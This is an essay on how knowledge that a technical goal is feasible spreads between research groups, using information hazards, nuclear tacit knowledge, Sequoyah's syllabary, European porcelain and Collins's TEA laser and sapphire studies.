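# How knowledge that a technical goal is feasible spreads among researchers

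## What spreads when a result becomes known

When a research group first reaches a technical goal, other groups learn that it is feasible, so money and years spent on it need not be wasted. Often the means of reaching it spread too. A paper may describe the method, a visitor may pick up the skill, and a manufacturer may eventually sell a machine that does the job. Scholars in fields from anthropology to marketing study this spread as diffusion. Diffusion affects how long the first group remains the only one to have reached the goal. The time between a first success and the first comparable success by someone else is the replication lag.

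A dispute over whole brain emulation has made the subject more pressing. Whole brain emulation is the attempt to write a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. A forum essay argues that people working towards this goal would speed up artificial intelligence whether or not they wanted to, because AI developers could use partial results long before anyone finished a whole brain. Much of the argument depends on the expectation that "methods, tools, confident knowledge that something can be done" will spread easily, partly through people who move and partly through stimulus diffusion, a term from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber. As Mair explains in *Diffusion, Cultural*, stimulus diffusion occurs when one culture takes over the general idea or principle of something from another, but not its specific meaning and purpose. When a technology spreads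 this way, the receivers usually don't get the method and have to invent it themselves.

The remark combines several things that may spread in different ways. A sentence can be enough to convey confidence that a goal is feasible, while a method may need a long document and a tool may need to be shipped. Passing on skill, which the list leaves out, may require someone who already has it. Evidence that one of these spreads fast therefore doesn't show that the others do.

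### Harm from true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which even without the details "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an adversary with many options gains from knowing which few deserve a closer look.

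Bostrom also notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will replicate it. He discusses this under idea hazards, but it seems worth treating separately, because a demonstration may add no new idea and still settle whether one published decades earlier would work.

None of this is an argument for secrecy. Bostrom's paper lists ways information can cause harm but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also says that the best response to many information hazards is to do nothing, since the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harms.

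Biologists and their regulators use a related term, dual-use research. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which advises governments and laboratories, applies the term to research conducted for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose results others could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. The framework covers the life sciences, but the organization considers the same principles applicable to other fields. The definition requires intentional misuse, and an AI company that used brain data to build a better product would not think it was misusing anything. That case fits more closely into Bostrom's category of development hazard, in which progress in a field increases what people can do and bad consequences follow without any particular enemy. The argument about brain emulation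 therefore needs a broader sense of dual-use research that includes both situations, namely research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

Rules exist mainly for biology. In the United States, the White House approved a new policy on 20 July 2026. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the policy replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research of concern and bars federal funding for the life-science research that poses the highest risks to society without matching benefits. Another of its aims is "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments". WHO warns in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential, and that no international standard exists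 for comparing the risks of such work with its benefits. Any such comparison would need an estimate of how much a finding helps other people, which depends on exactly what they get from it.

### Four things to gain from someone else's success

The least that spreads when a result becomes known is feasibility knowledge, which is justified confidence that a technical goal is achievable, without necessarily knowing how to achieve it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that anyone who now sets out to build a nuclear weapon avoids one problem that the first builders had, since "they know it is possible". The confidence has to be justified because a false boast can also produce confidence, and a laboratory that acts on one gains nothing.

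*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) uses Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means. Examples include blueprints, recipes and computer code.

Tacit knowledge remains with the people who did the work. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as knowledge that people carry in themselves rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". The working definition is broader, covering skill and judgement that people either cannot write down or have not written down.

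Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge, some much harder to pass on than others.

- Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that an experimenter keeps back, or that a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience arises when two groups attend to different variables, so that one does not think to mention a detail and the other does not think to ask.
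- Ostensive knowledge is what one can show by pointing but cannot get across in words or pictures.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although nobody has noticed that it does; a visitor copies it and neither side is aware of the transfer.
- Uncognizable knowledge resembles the ability to speak one's native language grammatically, which people acquire by living among speakers and exercise without knowing how.

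A longer paper would convey the first kind of tacit knowledge, if researchers were willing to write one. The fourth can become explicit as a science matures. Only the last might stay tacit permanently, and Collins treats even that as an open philosophical question.

Carrigan uses an example from Iran's uranium enrichment programme to show how simple the missing knowledge can be. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. The need to wear fabric gloves is now explicit knowledge, published in a physics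 magazine.

Finally, an artefact is a finished thing that others can copy or use directly, such as a device, a dataset, a program or a trained AI model. Someone who has the artefact may not need the other three. Dennis describes this happening with the polymerase chain reaction, a technique that multiplies a stretch of DNA. In the early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Later, manufacturers built the procedure into equipment that laboratories could buy, so newcomers needed training on the machine rather than an apprenticeship with a master. Where equipment is going to replace skill in this way, estimates of how hard a technique is to copy will go out of date.

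### Which channel carries what

The table gives the usual pattern. Its entries are tendencies, and a generous author or a careless employee can upset any of them.

| Channel | Feasibility knowledge | Explicit method | Tacit skill | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes, if readers trust the authors | Yes, as far as the authors choose to go | Very little | Only if data, code or models come with the paper |
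| Demonstration or product | Yes, strongly | Only what outsiders can infer | No | Yes, once it is on sale or free to download |
| Rumour | Weakly | Scraps | No | No |
| Visits | Yes, along with trust | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, as samples or materials |
| Job moves and emigration | Yes | Yes, from memory at least | Yes, most fully | Seldom lawfully |

Published papers are often not enough for another group to reproduce a result. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but Dennis reports that builders elsewhere often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate before building one in Washington. This shows that trained people were useful, but it doesn't establish how long a group with only the papers would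 have taken. Dennis thinks that, in general, a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

Personnel diffusion is the spread of knowledge through people who visit, change employer or emigrate. Collins observes that an experimenter who cannot make an apparatus work will often succeed after a stay in the laboratory of someone who can, or after that person has come to help. Visits spread belief as well as skill. In the case Collins followed, physicists from Glasgow came home from Moscow convinced of a measurement they had not yet seen anyone make.

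Carrigan finds that countries with successful nuclear programmes sent their own scientists abroad to learn, often at civilian laboratories, and then brought them back. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These countries have almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. After the Cold War, American officials feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, and paid for programmes to keep them at home. But they did little to monitor who was entering Russia to learn, and by 2003 the Russians had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at their reactor sites.

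Competitors can also learn without the first group's cooperation. Bostrom lists watching how a rival produces and markets its goods, taking the product apart, and hiring away employees. An adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may also conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom also raises the possibility that information leaks faster as the gap between competitors widens. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, racing ahead brings everyone to the next generation sooner without increasing the country's lead.

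### What feasibility knowledge does on its own

Even if other laboratories learn only that a result has been achieved, and perhaps a few of its visible features, that knowledge can change what they do in at least three ways. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers.

To begin with, the news can change the decision to try. A laboratory that looks only at expected returns will take up a project if

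P(feasible) × P(success, if feasible) × value > cost.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that would cost $20 million and be worth $200 million if it succeeded. Its staff think there is a 0.1 chance that the goal is feasible, and a 0.5 chance that they would reach it if it is. The expected value is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million = $10 million, half the cost, so the laboratory doesn't start the project. Then another group publicly succeeds. The probability that the goal is feasible rises to 1 and the expected value to $100 million, so the laboratory starts the project, though it has learned nothing about the method. A credible rumour might have been enough, because the expected value exceeds the cost once the probability of feasibility passes 0.2.

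By the same formula, a weak laboratory with a 0.05 chance of success if the goal is feasible has an expected value of only $10 million even when feasibility is certain, so it still stays out. Being second may also be worth less than being first. If the value to the stronger laboratory drops below $40 million because the first group has taken the market, that laboratory has a reason not to pursue the goal even though it now knows the goal is feasible.

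*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes a wider social version of this effect, in which belief that a technology will succeed attracts inventors' effort, investors' money and users, and so helps it succeed. MacKenzie's example is Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate, which guided the decisions that kept the doubling going. Such belief can go well beyond the evidence, and MacKenzie adds that many technological prophecies have failed because of physical or social obstacles. A working demonstration removes much of the doubt about whether a technology is physically possible, but doubts about its commercial success can remain.

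The laboratory must then find a method. Suppose there are ten equally likely approaches, exactly one of which works, and the laboratory tries them one after another. On average it needs (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 tries. If visible traits of the success, such as its size, speed or materials, rule out seven of the ten, the average falls to (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. At two months a try, that is four months instead of eleven. Knowing only that the goal is feasible would not save this time, because it rules out none of the ten approaches. The laboratory must also read the traits correctly. If it wrongly rules out the approach that works, it will fail three times before going back to the other seven, and will need seven tries on average, including those failures, compared with 5.5 if it had no clue.

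The remaining effect concerns persistence. Suppose a laboratory starts with a credence of 0.5 that the goal is feasible, and that each independent try has a 0.3 chance of success if it is. After three failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(feasible | three failures) = (0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

The staff now put the chance that the next try will work at about 0.08, down from 0.15, and they may well decide to stop. After the same three failures, a laboratory that knows the goal is feasible still puts the chance at 0.3. It keeps going, because even with a 0.3 chance on each try, three failures in a row should happen about a third of the time.

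Collins quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium-neon lasers as staff projects. Lining up the device took so much patience that the physicist thought nobody would believe it could work without knowing so beforehand: "Once you know it will go you can do it." This is one person's recollection, and the builders presumably had a description of the laser as well as the knowledge that it worked. It is therefore weak evidence for the effect of feasibility knowledge alone, but it does describe the mechanism.

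The model leaves out knowledge of how hard the task is, which Collins considers essential. Suppose a laboratory wrongly expects that, if the goal is feasible, each try will succeed nine times in ten. After three failures, it will cut its credence in feasibility from 0.5 to about 0.001. Even a laboratory that trusts the original report may conclude that its own staff lack the ability to repeat the result. Collins therefore proposes that experimenters publish how many attempts their first success took and how many they still need. Collins's example lists 17 months and around 165 runs before the first result, and around seven runs for each new sample after that. A reader who knew those figures would give little weight to three or even thirty failures.

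## Porcelain and the Cherokee syllabary: reinvention from the bare idea

In his 1940 paper "Stimulus Diffusion", Alfred Kroeber looked for cases in which people had much less to go on than a published report. He described situations in which nothing stops people from wanting to adopt a foreign system, but there are "difficulties in regard to the transmission of the concrete content" (quoted in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1940*). The system's owners may keep the details secret, or nobody may speak the right language.

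Kroeber thought this kind of borrowing hard to detect long afterwards. Historians usually prove that one culture borrowed from another by finding details that the two share, but in stimulus diffusion the details don't spread. After a thousand years, the only remaining evidence may be two rather different things in two places. Kroeber therefore relied on recent examples for which documents survive, mainly European porcelain and the writing system that Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith also known as George Guess, invented for the Cherokee language. Older cases, such as resemblances between the art of ancient Greece and India, are much less certain.

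### Sequoyah's search

Sequoyah spoke only Cherokee and could not read English, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Sequoyah*. He knew, however, that white people could send each other messages on paper. In the winter of 1828 Samuel Knapp, an American lecturer, interviewed him in Washington through two interpreters and asked how his work on the syllabary had begun. Sequoyah recalled an argument among Cherokee warriors over a letter they had found on a prisoner. Most thought the "talking leaf" was a gift from the Great Spirit to the white man, but Sequoyah thought white people had discovered it themselves.

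All of these men knew that writing worked, but only one of the two opinions gave a Cherokee any reason to attempt it. If writing was a divine gift, its success among white people was no evidence that anyone else could produce it. Knowing that something is feasible thus involves judging who can do it, as well as observing that someone has.

Two early accounts describe what Sequoyah tried, and they don't quite agree. One, from a friend who had lived near him, appeared in August 1828 in the Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper. In this version he began with a separate sign for every word. After about a year he had several thousand signs and gave the plan up as hopeless. He tried several other methods before he thought of dividing words into parts, and he soon noticed that the same parts recurred in different words. He then listened to speeches and remembered any syllable he had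 no sign for until he could make one. The friend believed that this last stage took about a month.

In Knapp's version, Sequoyah set out from the start to find all the sounds of the language, relying on the sharper ears of his wife and children. He first tried to represent the sounds with pictures of birds and beasts, dropped that as too difficult, and turned to arbitrary signs. When he thought he was nearly finished, he had about 200 of them, and his daughter helped him cut the number to 86. Both accounts are secondhand, one of them through interpreters, so the order of events is uncertain. In both, he abandoned at least one whole approach and ended with far fewer signs than he had at first.

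The structure of Cherokee explains why so few signs were enough. Most signs stand for a consonant sound followed by one of six vowels. Twelve consonant rows and one row of vowels alone, with six signs in each row, make 78. A handful of extra signs, such as one for *s* alone, bring the total to the mid-eighties.

Sources disagree on how long the whole search took. The usual dates are 1809 for the start and 1821 for completion, but Jordan (2017), in *Writing*, says Sequoyah demonstrated a working syllabary to tribal elders by 1812. That gives a range of three to twelve years, and the longer span includes a war. According to the newspaper, friends and neighbours told him that only a madman or an idiot would go on.

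Sequoyah had slightly more than the bare idea. The friend mentions an English spelling book, from which Sequoyah took some of the shapes but not their sounds. Jordan points out that the sign that looks like a K stands for *tso*. He could have learned something more useful from the book, since anyone who leafs through English print can see that a small set of marks recurs on every page. If the story of the several thousand word-signs is right, he either didn't take that hint or didn't have the book yet.

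Other Cherokees did not have to repeat any of this, but they did need convincing, which Sequoyah did by demonstration. Knapp describes him sending his daughter out of earshot, writing down whatever his visitors chose to say, and calling her back to read it aloud. The tribe then picked several young men for him to teach, watched them for months, and examined them separately. The Cherokee Phoenix instead credits a letter that one of his pupils in Arkansas wrote to friends in the East. Sequoyah carried the letter there sealed and read it aloud. Several people then decided to learn the syllabary and did so in a few days.

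According to Thomas (2008), in *Creating Cherokee Print*, thousands of Cherokees could read and write within months of the 1821 demonstration, and within fourteen years more than half of the households in the Cherokee Nation had a reader. Many of the early reports came from chiefs and missionaries with reason to be enthusiastic, but the Cherokee government also committed money. It resolved in October 1825 to buy type and set up a printing office, and the newspaper's first issue came out in February 1828. The syllabary took years to invent, but pupils learned it in days because they were given the method itself and a teacher.

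### Centuries of looking at porcelain

Europeans had known of Chinese porcelain since at least the time of Marco Polo, around 1300, and Portuguese ships brought it home in quantity from the sixteenth century. Buyers could examine it closely, but they could not see that it combined two minerals: kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at great heat, and a feldspar-bearing rock that the Chinese called petuntse, which melts and binds the clay into a hard, translucent body. The mixture needs a kiln that reaches about 1,300°C.

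The first Europeans known to have made much progress toward making porcelain worked in Florence for Francesco de' Medici, the Grand Duke of Tuscany. In 1575 the Venetian ambassador reported that Francesco had found the secret after ten years, with help from a man from the Levant. The workshop had actually made a good imitation, now called soft-paste porcelain, by mixing white clay with powdered glass-like material and firing it at a lower temperature than true porcelain needs. Many pieces warped or cracked in the kiln, and production faded after Francesco's death in 1587.

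The Florentine mistake was reasonable. Porcelain looks glassy, so a potter would naturally think of adding glass, and Near Eastern potters already made fine white wares in a similar way. If the helper from the Levant knew those wares, his knowledge would have reinforced the mistake.

True porcelain came more than a century later, in Saxony. Its ruler, Augustus the Strong, collected Asian porcelain by the thousand and was holding a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, captive in the hope that he would make gold. The mathematician and natural philosopher Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses, drew Böttger into the search for porcelain. A laboratory note of January 1708 records seven trial mixtures. One was clay alone, and the other six combined clay and alabaster in proportions from 4:1 to 9:1. Of those six, the three with the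 least alabaster came out white and translucent. Böttger announced his success to Augustus in 1709, and in 1710 Augustus founded the factory that soon moved into the castle at Meissen.

A European description of the Chinese method arrived only after this. François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a Jesuit missionary, had converts among the potters of Jingdezhen, the centre of the Chinese industry. In letters of 1712 and 1722, he named the two minerals, petuntse and kaolin, and described how the workshops prepared, glazed and fired the ware. He also repeated a local joke about Europeans who had taken petuntse home without kaolin and tried to make a body with flesh and no bones. The letters cannot have helped Böttger. The Saxon recipe also shows this, because it used alabaster as the melting ingredient instead of petuntse.

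### Why one search took so much longer

Sequoyah and the potters of Europe were sure that what they wanted to make was possible, because they could look at examples, but they had no account of how to make it. Sequoyah needed at most twelve years from the start of his work, while Europe needed about 130, counting from Francesco's workshop in 1575. Knowing that the goal was feasible therefore did not determine how long replication took, even to within an order of magnitude.

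The comparison makes reinvention look a little faster in the Cherokee case than it was. Cherokee delegates agreed to a written treaty in London as early as 1730, so their people had known about writing for some eighty years before Sequoyah began. Sequoyah is also famous because he succeeded. The New Georgia Encyclopedia calls him the only member of a nonliterate group ever to devise a successful writing system single-handedly. Others dispute that he was the only one, but such people are certainly rare, and a great many societies saw writing without devising a system of their own. Jordan notes that the advantages of writing were not necessarily obvious to everyone who encountered it. The search took one gifted and stubborn man twelve years, and we can infer little from that about how long a typical society would take to begin.

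Even with that allowance, the two problems were very different. Sequoyah worked from the speech around him and could write with a nail on bark. A potter needed a particular clay and could not tell from a finished cup which clay it was, or whether there was any within reach.

Sequoyah also had far more workable solutions open to him than the porcelain makers did. Any set of signs that Cherokees could learn would do, whether or not it resembled English writing, and he could replace a bad sign without disturbing the others. In porcelain, the clay, the melting ingredient, the proportions and the heat all have to be right at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop must choose among ten clays, ten melting ingredients, seven proportions and four temperatures, which gives 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 = 2,800 combinations. If only one clay, one ingredient, three of the proportions and one temperature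 will work, then three combinations succeed, and a workshop that tries combinations in random order needs (2,800 + 1) / (3 + 1), or about 700, trials on average to find one. If its kiln cannot reach the right temperature, every trial will fail, and the workshop may not be able to tell why from the ruined samples.

Sequoyah could also test a guess faster than a potter could. He could write a sentence and have his daughter read it back within minutes, and he could tell he was getting closer because new words needed fewer and fewer new signs. A potter had to prepare the clay, heat a kiln for hours and wait for it to cool, and the attempt usually failed. Testing improved in Saxony partly because Tschirnhaus's lenses could heat small samples to very high temperatures and the laboratory compared mixtures in a planned series. These changes seem to explain the timing better than any gain in confidence,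 since Europeans had been confident for centuries that porcelain could be made.

### How the secret left Meissen

Augustus tried to keep the method in Saxony. The manufactory occupied a castle on a rock, and its managers made sure that one man knew the recipe for the paste and another the recipe for the glaze. The method stayed secret for less than ten years.

Claudius Innocentius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, wanted to set up a rival works. In 1717 he recruited Christoph Conrad Hunger, a gilder and enameller from Meissen who claimed to know the secret. Hunger knew only part of it, and the trials failed. In 1719 du Paquier brought over Samuel Stölzel, who had worked with the paste and the kilns, and within months Vienna was making true porcelain with clay from the same Saxon source as Meissen. Stölzel went back the following year, reportedly after wrecking some of the stock, but the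 Vienna works carried on.

Hunger moved to Venice, where the Vezzi family's factory also made porcelain with Saxon clay and closed in 1727, when the supply stopped. In the 1740s the Russian court hired him to found a works in St Petersburg. He produced almost nothing usable in several years, and Dmitry Vinogradov, the Russian chemist assigned to learn from him, eventually worked out a recipe through his own experiments. Former employees therefore differ in how much useful knowledge they can pass on. Hunger had been inside the castle and could talk about porcelain with authority, but getting a kiln to work depended on Stölzel.

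In the invented example above, a workshop that learns the right clay and the right melting ingredient has only 28 combinations left, and needs about seven trials instead of 700. In principle, a document can give that information as well as a worker can. William Cookworthy, an apothecary in Plymouth, learned of the two minerals from d'Entrecolles's account and recognised both in Cornwall. But he did not take out a patent until 1768, 56 years after the first letter, whereas Vienna had needed nine years from the founding of Meissen. The gap reflects the supply of materials as well as people's skill, because Cookworthy had to find his own deposits and learn to fire them, while du Paquier could hire a man who had done the firing and buy clay that was known to work.

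### Telling stimulus diffusion from independent invention

An obvious objection to Kroeber's idea is that it can explain anything. A historian can attribute similarities between two peoples' things to copying and, when the things differ in every detail, still claim that one people borrowed the idea from the other. Kroeber himself warned that the principle could serve "wildly speculative leaps of historic fancy".

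It is sometimes unclear whether a society borrowed an idea or came up with it independently. Writing appeared in Egypt and in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, at nearly the same time, in scripts that look very different. Scholars used to assume that Sumer came first and gave Egypt the idea. Then archaeologists found Egyptian signs from between 3300 and 3200 BC, and Jordan concludes that the influence, if there was any, could as easily have run the other way. The signs themselves can't establish whether either society influenced the other.

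Even where there was contact, resemblance can exaggerate how much was copied. Modern printed Cherokee looks European partly because of Samuel Worcester, the missionary who arranged for the type to be cast. Thomas reports that Worcester expected to use English small capitals for sixteen of the characters, which would therefore need no new moulds. For one of them he used an upright S, where earlier copies show the character lying on its side. A scholar who had only the newspapers would overestimate how much Sequoyah had copied.

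We have better evidence about the inventors for Sequoyah and Meissen than for Sumer and Egypt. *Diffusion, Cultural* explains that the archaeologist Paul Tolstoy distinguished diffusion as an event, which can be demonstrated, from diffusion as an explanation, which remains open to argument. The event is well documented in both of Kroeber's main cases. Sequoyah told an interviewer that he had seen a letter and wondered how it worked, and Augustus's cabinets were full of the porcelain that his chemists were trying to match.

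The explanation is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Kroeber held that Europeans would have made porcelain much later, if at all, without the Chinese example. The equivalent claim about Sequoyah is very strong, since a lone inventor with no notion of writing would hardly have spent years devising a script. The claim is weaker for porcelain, because German potters already fired stoneware at temperatures not far below those porcelain needs, and might in time have tried whiter clays for reasons of their own.

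## The TEA laser: news travelled in print, skill travelled with people

Europe's potters had the finished cup but no recipe. Researchers who hear of a modern result usually also get an article with diagrams, measurements and a description of the method. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examined whether a competent group with the right equipment could repeat a result by reading such an article. It studied a new kind of laser that several British laboratories were trying to build at the same time.

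### A laser that was not supposed to work

A transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser gets its energy from an electric discharge through a gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure. Above a very low pressure, though, the discharge usually collapses into a narrow spark, called an arc, instead of filling the gas evenly. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Collins gives the laboratory the pseudonym Origin. Its staff sent the current across the beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses too short for an arc to form.

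Origin had first run the device early in 1968. Its staff built it by trial and error, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. By that autumn they had a more sophisticated version, and both stayed classified for two years. Origin submitted an article in late 1969, but the journal rejected it because a referee found it not particularly interesting. Origin then held a news conference. Most British scientists in the field learned of the success from a short note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970 about a "plywood laser" (one version had a plywood box for its cavity). A full article did not appear in a physics journal until June.

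A few lines in a magazine were therefore enough to spread the knowledge that a TEA laser was feasible, even though experts had thought it impossible. The note may also have given readers a rough idea of how hard the laser was to build, since a device that works in a plywood box presumably doesn't need precise engineering throughout. Collins doesn't report how many groups took up the problem because of the news, but eighteen months later seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

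### Following the laser from bench to bench

Collins, then a sociology student, found these seven laboratories in the summer of 1971 by asking at each one for the names of others, a method called snowball sampling. Because this method can miss a group that nobody knows about, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the main public funder of research, and searched for articles that cited the original papers. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already had. Five of the seven were university departments and two belonged to the government. He interviewed staff at each, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

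The laser suited this kind of study because success was easy to recognise. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview about his career, Collins recalls that anything in the path of a working TEA laser would smoke or burst into flames. A physicist might believe they had understood every article and still have a laser that did not work.

Money was not much of an obstacle either. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. The later double-discharge laser could take several weeks because of the machining.

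### What the articles left out

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports. Several groups had tried, and there was plenty to read, with about thirteen articles citing the original paper appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins mapped twelve links through which laboratories got the knowledge they used. Four involved a long-term move, such as a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The other eight depended on visits and calls, often repeated, because an attempt might well fail even after a visit.

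The authors were partly to blame for this. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and some of Collins's interviewees thought the articles would have done more harm than good to someone trying to build the laser.

But Origin's staff could not have written a complete recipe even if they had wanted to. One developer of the double-discharge laser had four theories of how it worked, and they contradicted each other. This caused trouble for laboratories learning to make the electrodes. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory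 had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratory that had attempted exact machining could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. The equations may have been correct, but they came with no indication of how closely anyone needed to follow them.

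Sources could also overlook things that mattered. A member of Origin once realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that people in the field then thought quite insignificant. The member noticed this only because of previous experience.

Having a working laser to copy did not guarantee success. One British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what its members took to be an exact copy of a laser that ran successfully elsewhere. They couldn't get it to work or explain why it failed, and they gave up. A later episode suggests what they may have been missing. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, quotes Collins's account of watching Bob Harrison, who already had one working laser, build a second. Collins noticed that some wires in the new machine were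 thinner, and a graduate student agreed that this might spoil the discharge. Harrison correctly ignored the difference. A builder without his experience might have spent months checking the many differences between the two machines, because a circuit diagram doesn't show which ones are harmless.

Every laboratory that successfully taught another to build the laser had a working one of its own. Two of Collins's interviewees described trying to learn by talking to someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. In a 1985 book that Thornton quotes, Collins adds that some learners failed even though their informant had built a laser and, as far as Collins could tell, held nothing back.

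### Hosts who answered only what visitors asked

Hosts often held something back, although nearly every laboratory described itself as open to visitors and nobody told Collins of an outright refusal. One scientist claimed always to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some laboratories demonstrated only part of their apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, an effective tactic against a visitor who doesn't yet know what to ask about.

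The universities gave each other very little help. Inside Britain, most of the useful knowledge came from one defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead that it had little to fear from sharing, whereas the universities worried that better-equipped competitors would use their ideas to overtake them. Many of these groups hadn't heard of one another, which explains some of the isolation. But they arranged no new contacts after Collins told them the names. He later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and still nobody got in touch.

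Personal ties helped determine which laboratories could learn from others. Eleven of the twelve links between laboratories involved earlier exchanges of information or direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a member of the learning laboratory had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with a letter to strangers was fragile until the learners placed students at the source laboratory.

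Two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of the laser and received engineers' drawings and continuing advice with the licence, far more than any reader of the articles got. One British laboratory whose own attempt had failed eventually bought a finished laser. Teaching others also took up the inventors' time. One of them reported travelling 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and said the demand for talks had stopped development for a full year.

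### How much the laser study can prove

Collins presents the study as an illustration of an argument he already held, and says the case probably suits that argument unusually well. Because the technique was new, physicists had not learned its skills in training, as they would have with an older one. In the interview he says he expected from the start that people would learn to build lasers much as they learn a language. He got the term "tacit knowledge" later, from a referee. His expectation may have influenced what he noticed in conversation, but it could hardly have affected whether a laser was able to burn things.

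The sample is also small, though Collins doesn't say exactly how many groups tried to build the laser from print alone. If there were four, each with a 0.4 chance of success, all four would fail with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, so a few failures don't rule out that the articles were of considerable use. It is also unclear how long those groups would have kept trying if they had had no alternative. A physicist who can telephone someone with a working laser has little reason to spend another year on the articles. The study is good evidence that groups normally learned to build the laser through personal contact, but weaker evidence that this was the only possible way.

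Collins accepts that a group might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with the double-discharge version, although they seem not to have thought of the simpler design. For groups this close, the Canadian articles may have made little difference.

The articles also improved. A later one, in an instrument-makers' journal, included scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory was using it to build a laser when Collins wrote. Its staff had begun by phoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to have an outside workshop make the electrodes, using graphite instead of aluminium. Collins didn't know whether they would succeed, but the article shows that within a few years the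 builders could write down much of what they had earlier been able to pass on only in person.

### Sapphire: doubt about the result itself

Researchers needed little persuading that the TEA laser existed. Collins's 2001 sapphire study, by contrast, concerned a Russian measurement that many Western physicists were unsure whether to believe.

The quality factor of a material, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves in a time

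t = Q × ln 2 / (πf).

A group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. The highest Q anyone else could achieve was about 50 million, at which the vibration would halve in less than five minutes. Physicists in the United States, Australia and Scotland wanted to repeat the Russian result because they needed mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors. They did not succeed until the summer of 1999, some twenty years after the original measurements.

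There were good reasons to believe the Russians. The result broke no physical law, and errors in this experiment usually make Q look too low, because a vibrating crystal can lose energy in many unnoticed ways but can hardly gain any by accident. But the method had a reputation for "black magic", and Western physicists knew little about how to rank Russian laboratories. They also suspected that the result might depend on special crystals grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to deny this. If they were right, practising with ordinary sapphire would not help. The publications therefore did not give all their readers good reason to be confident that they could achieve the same result.

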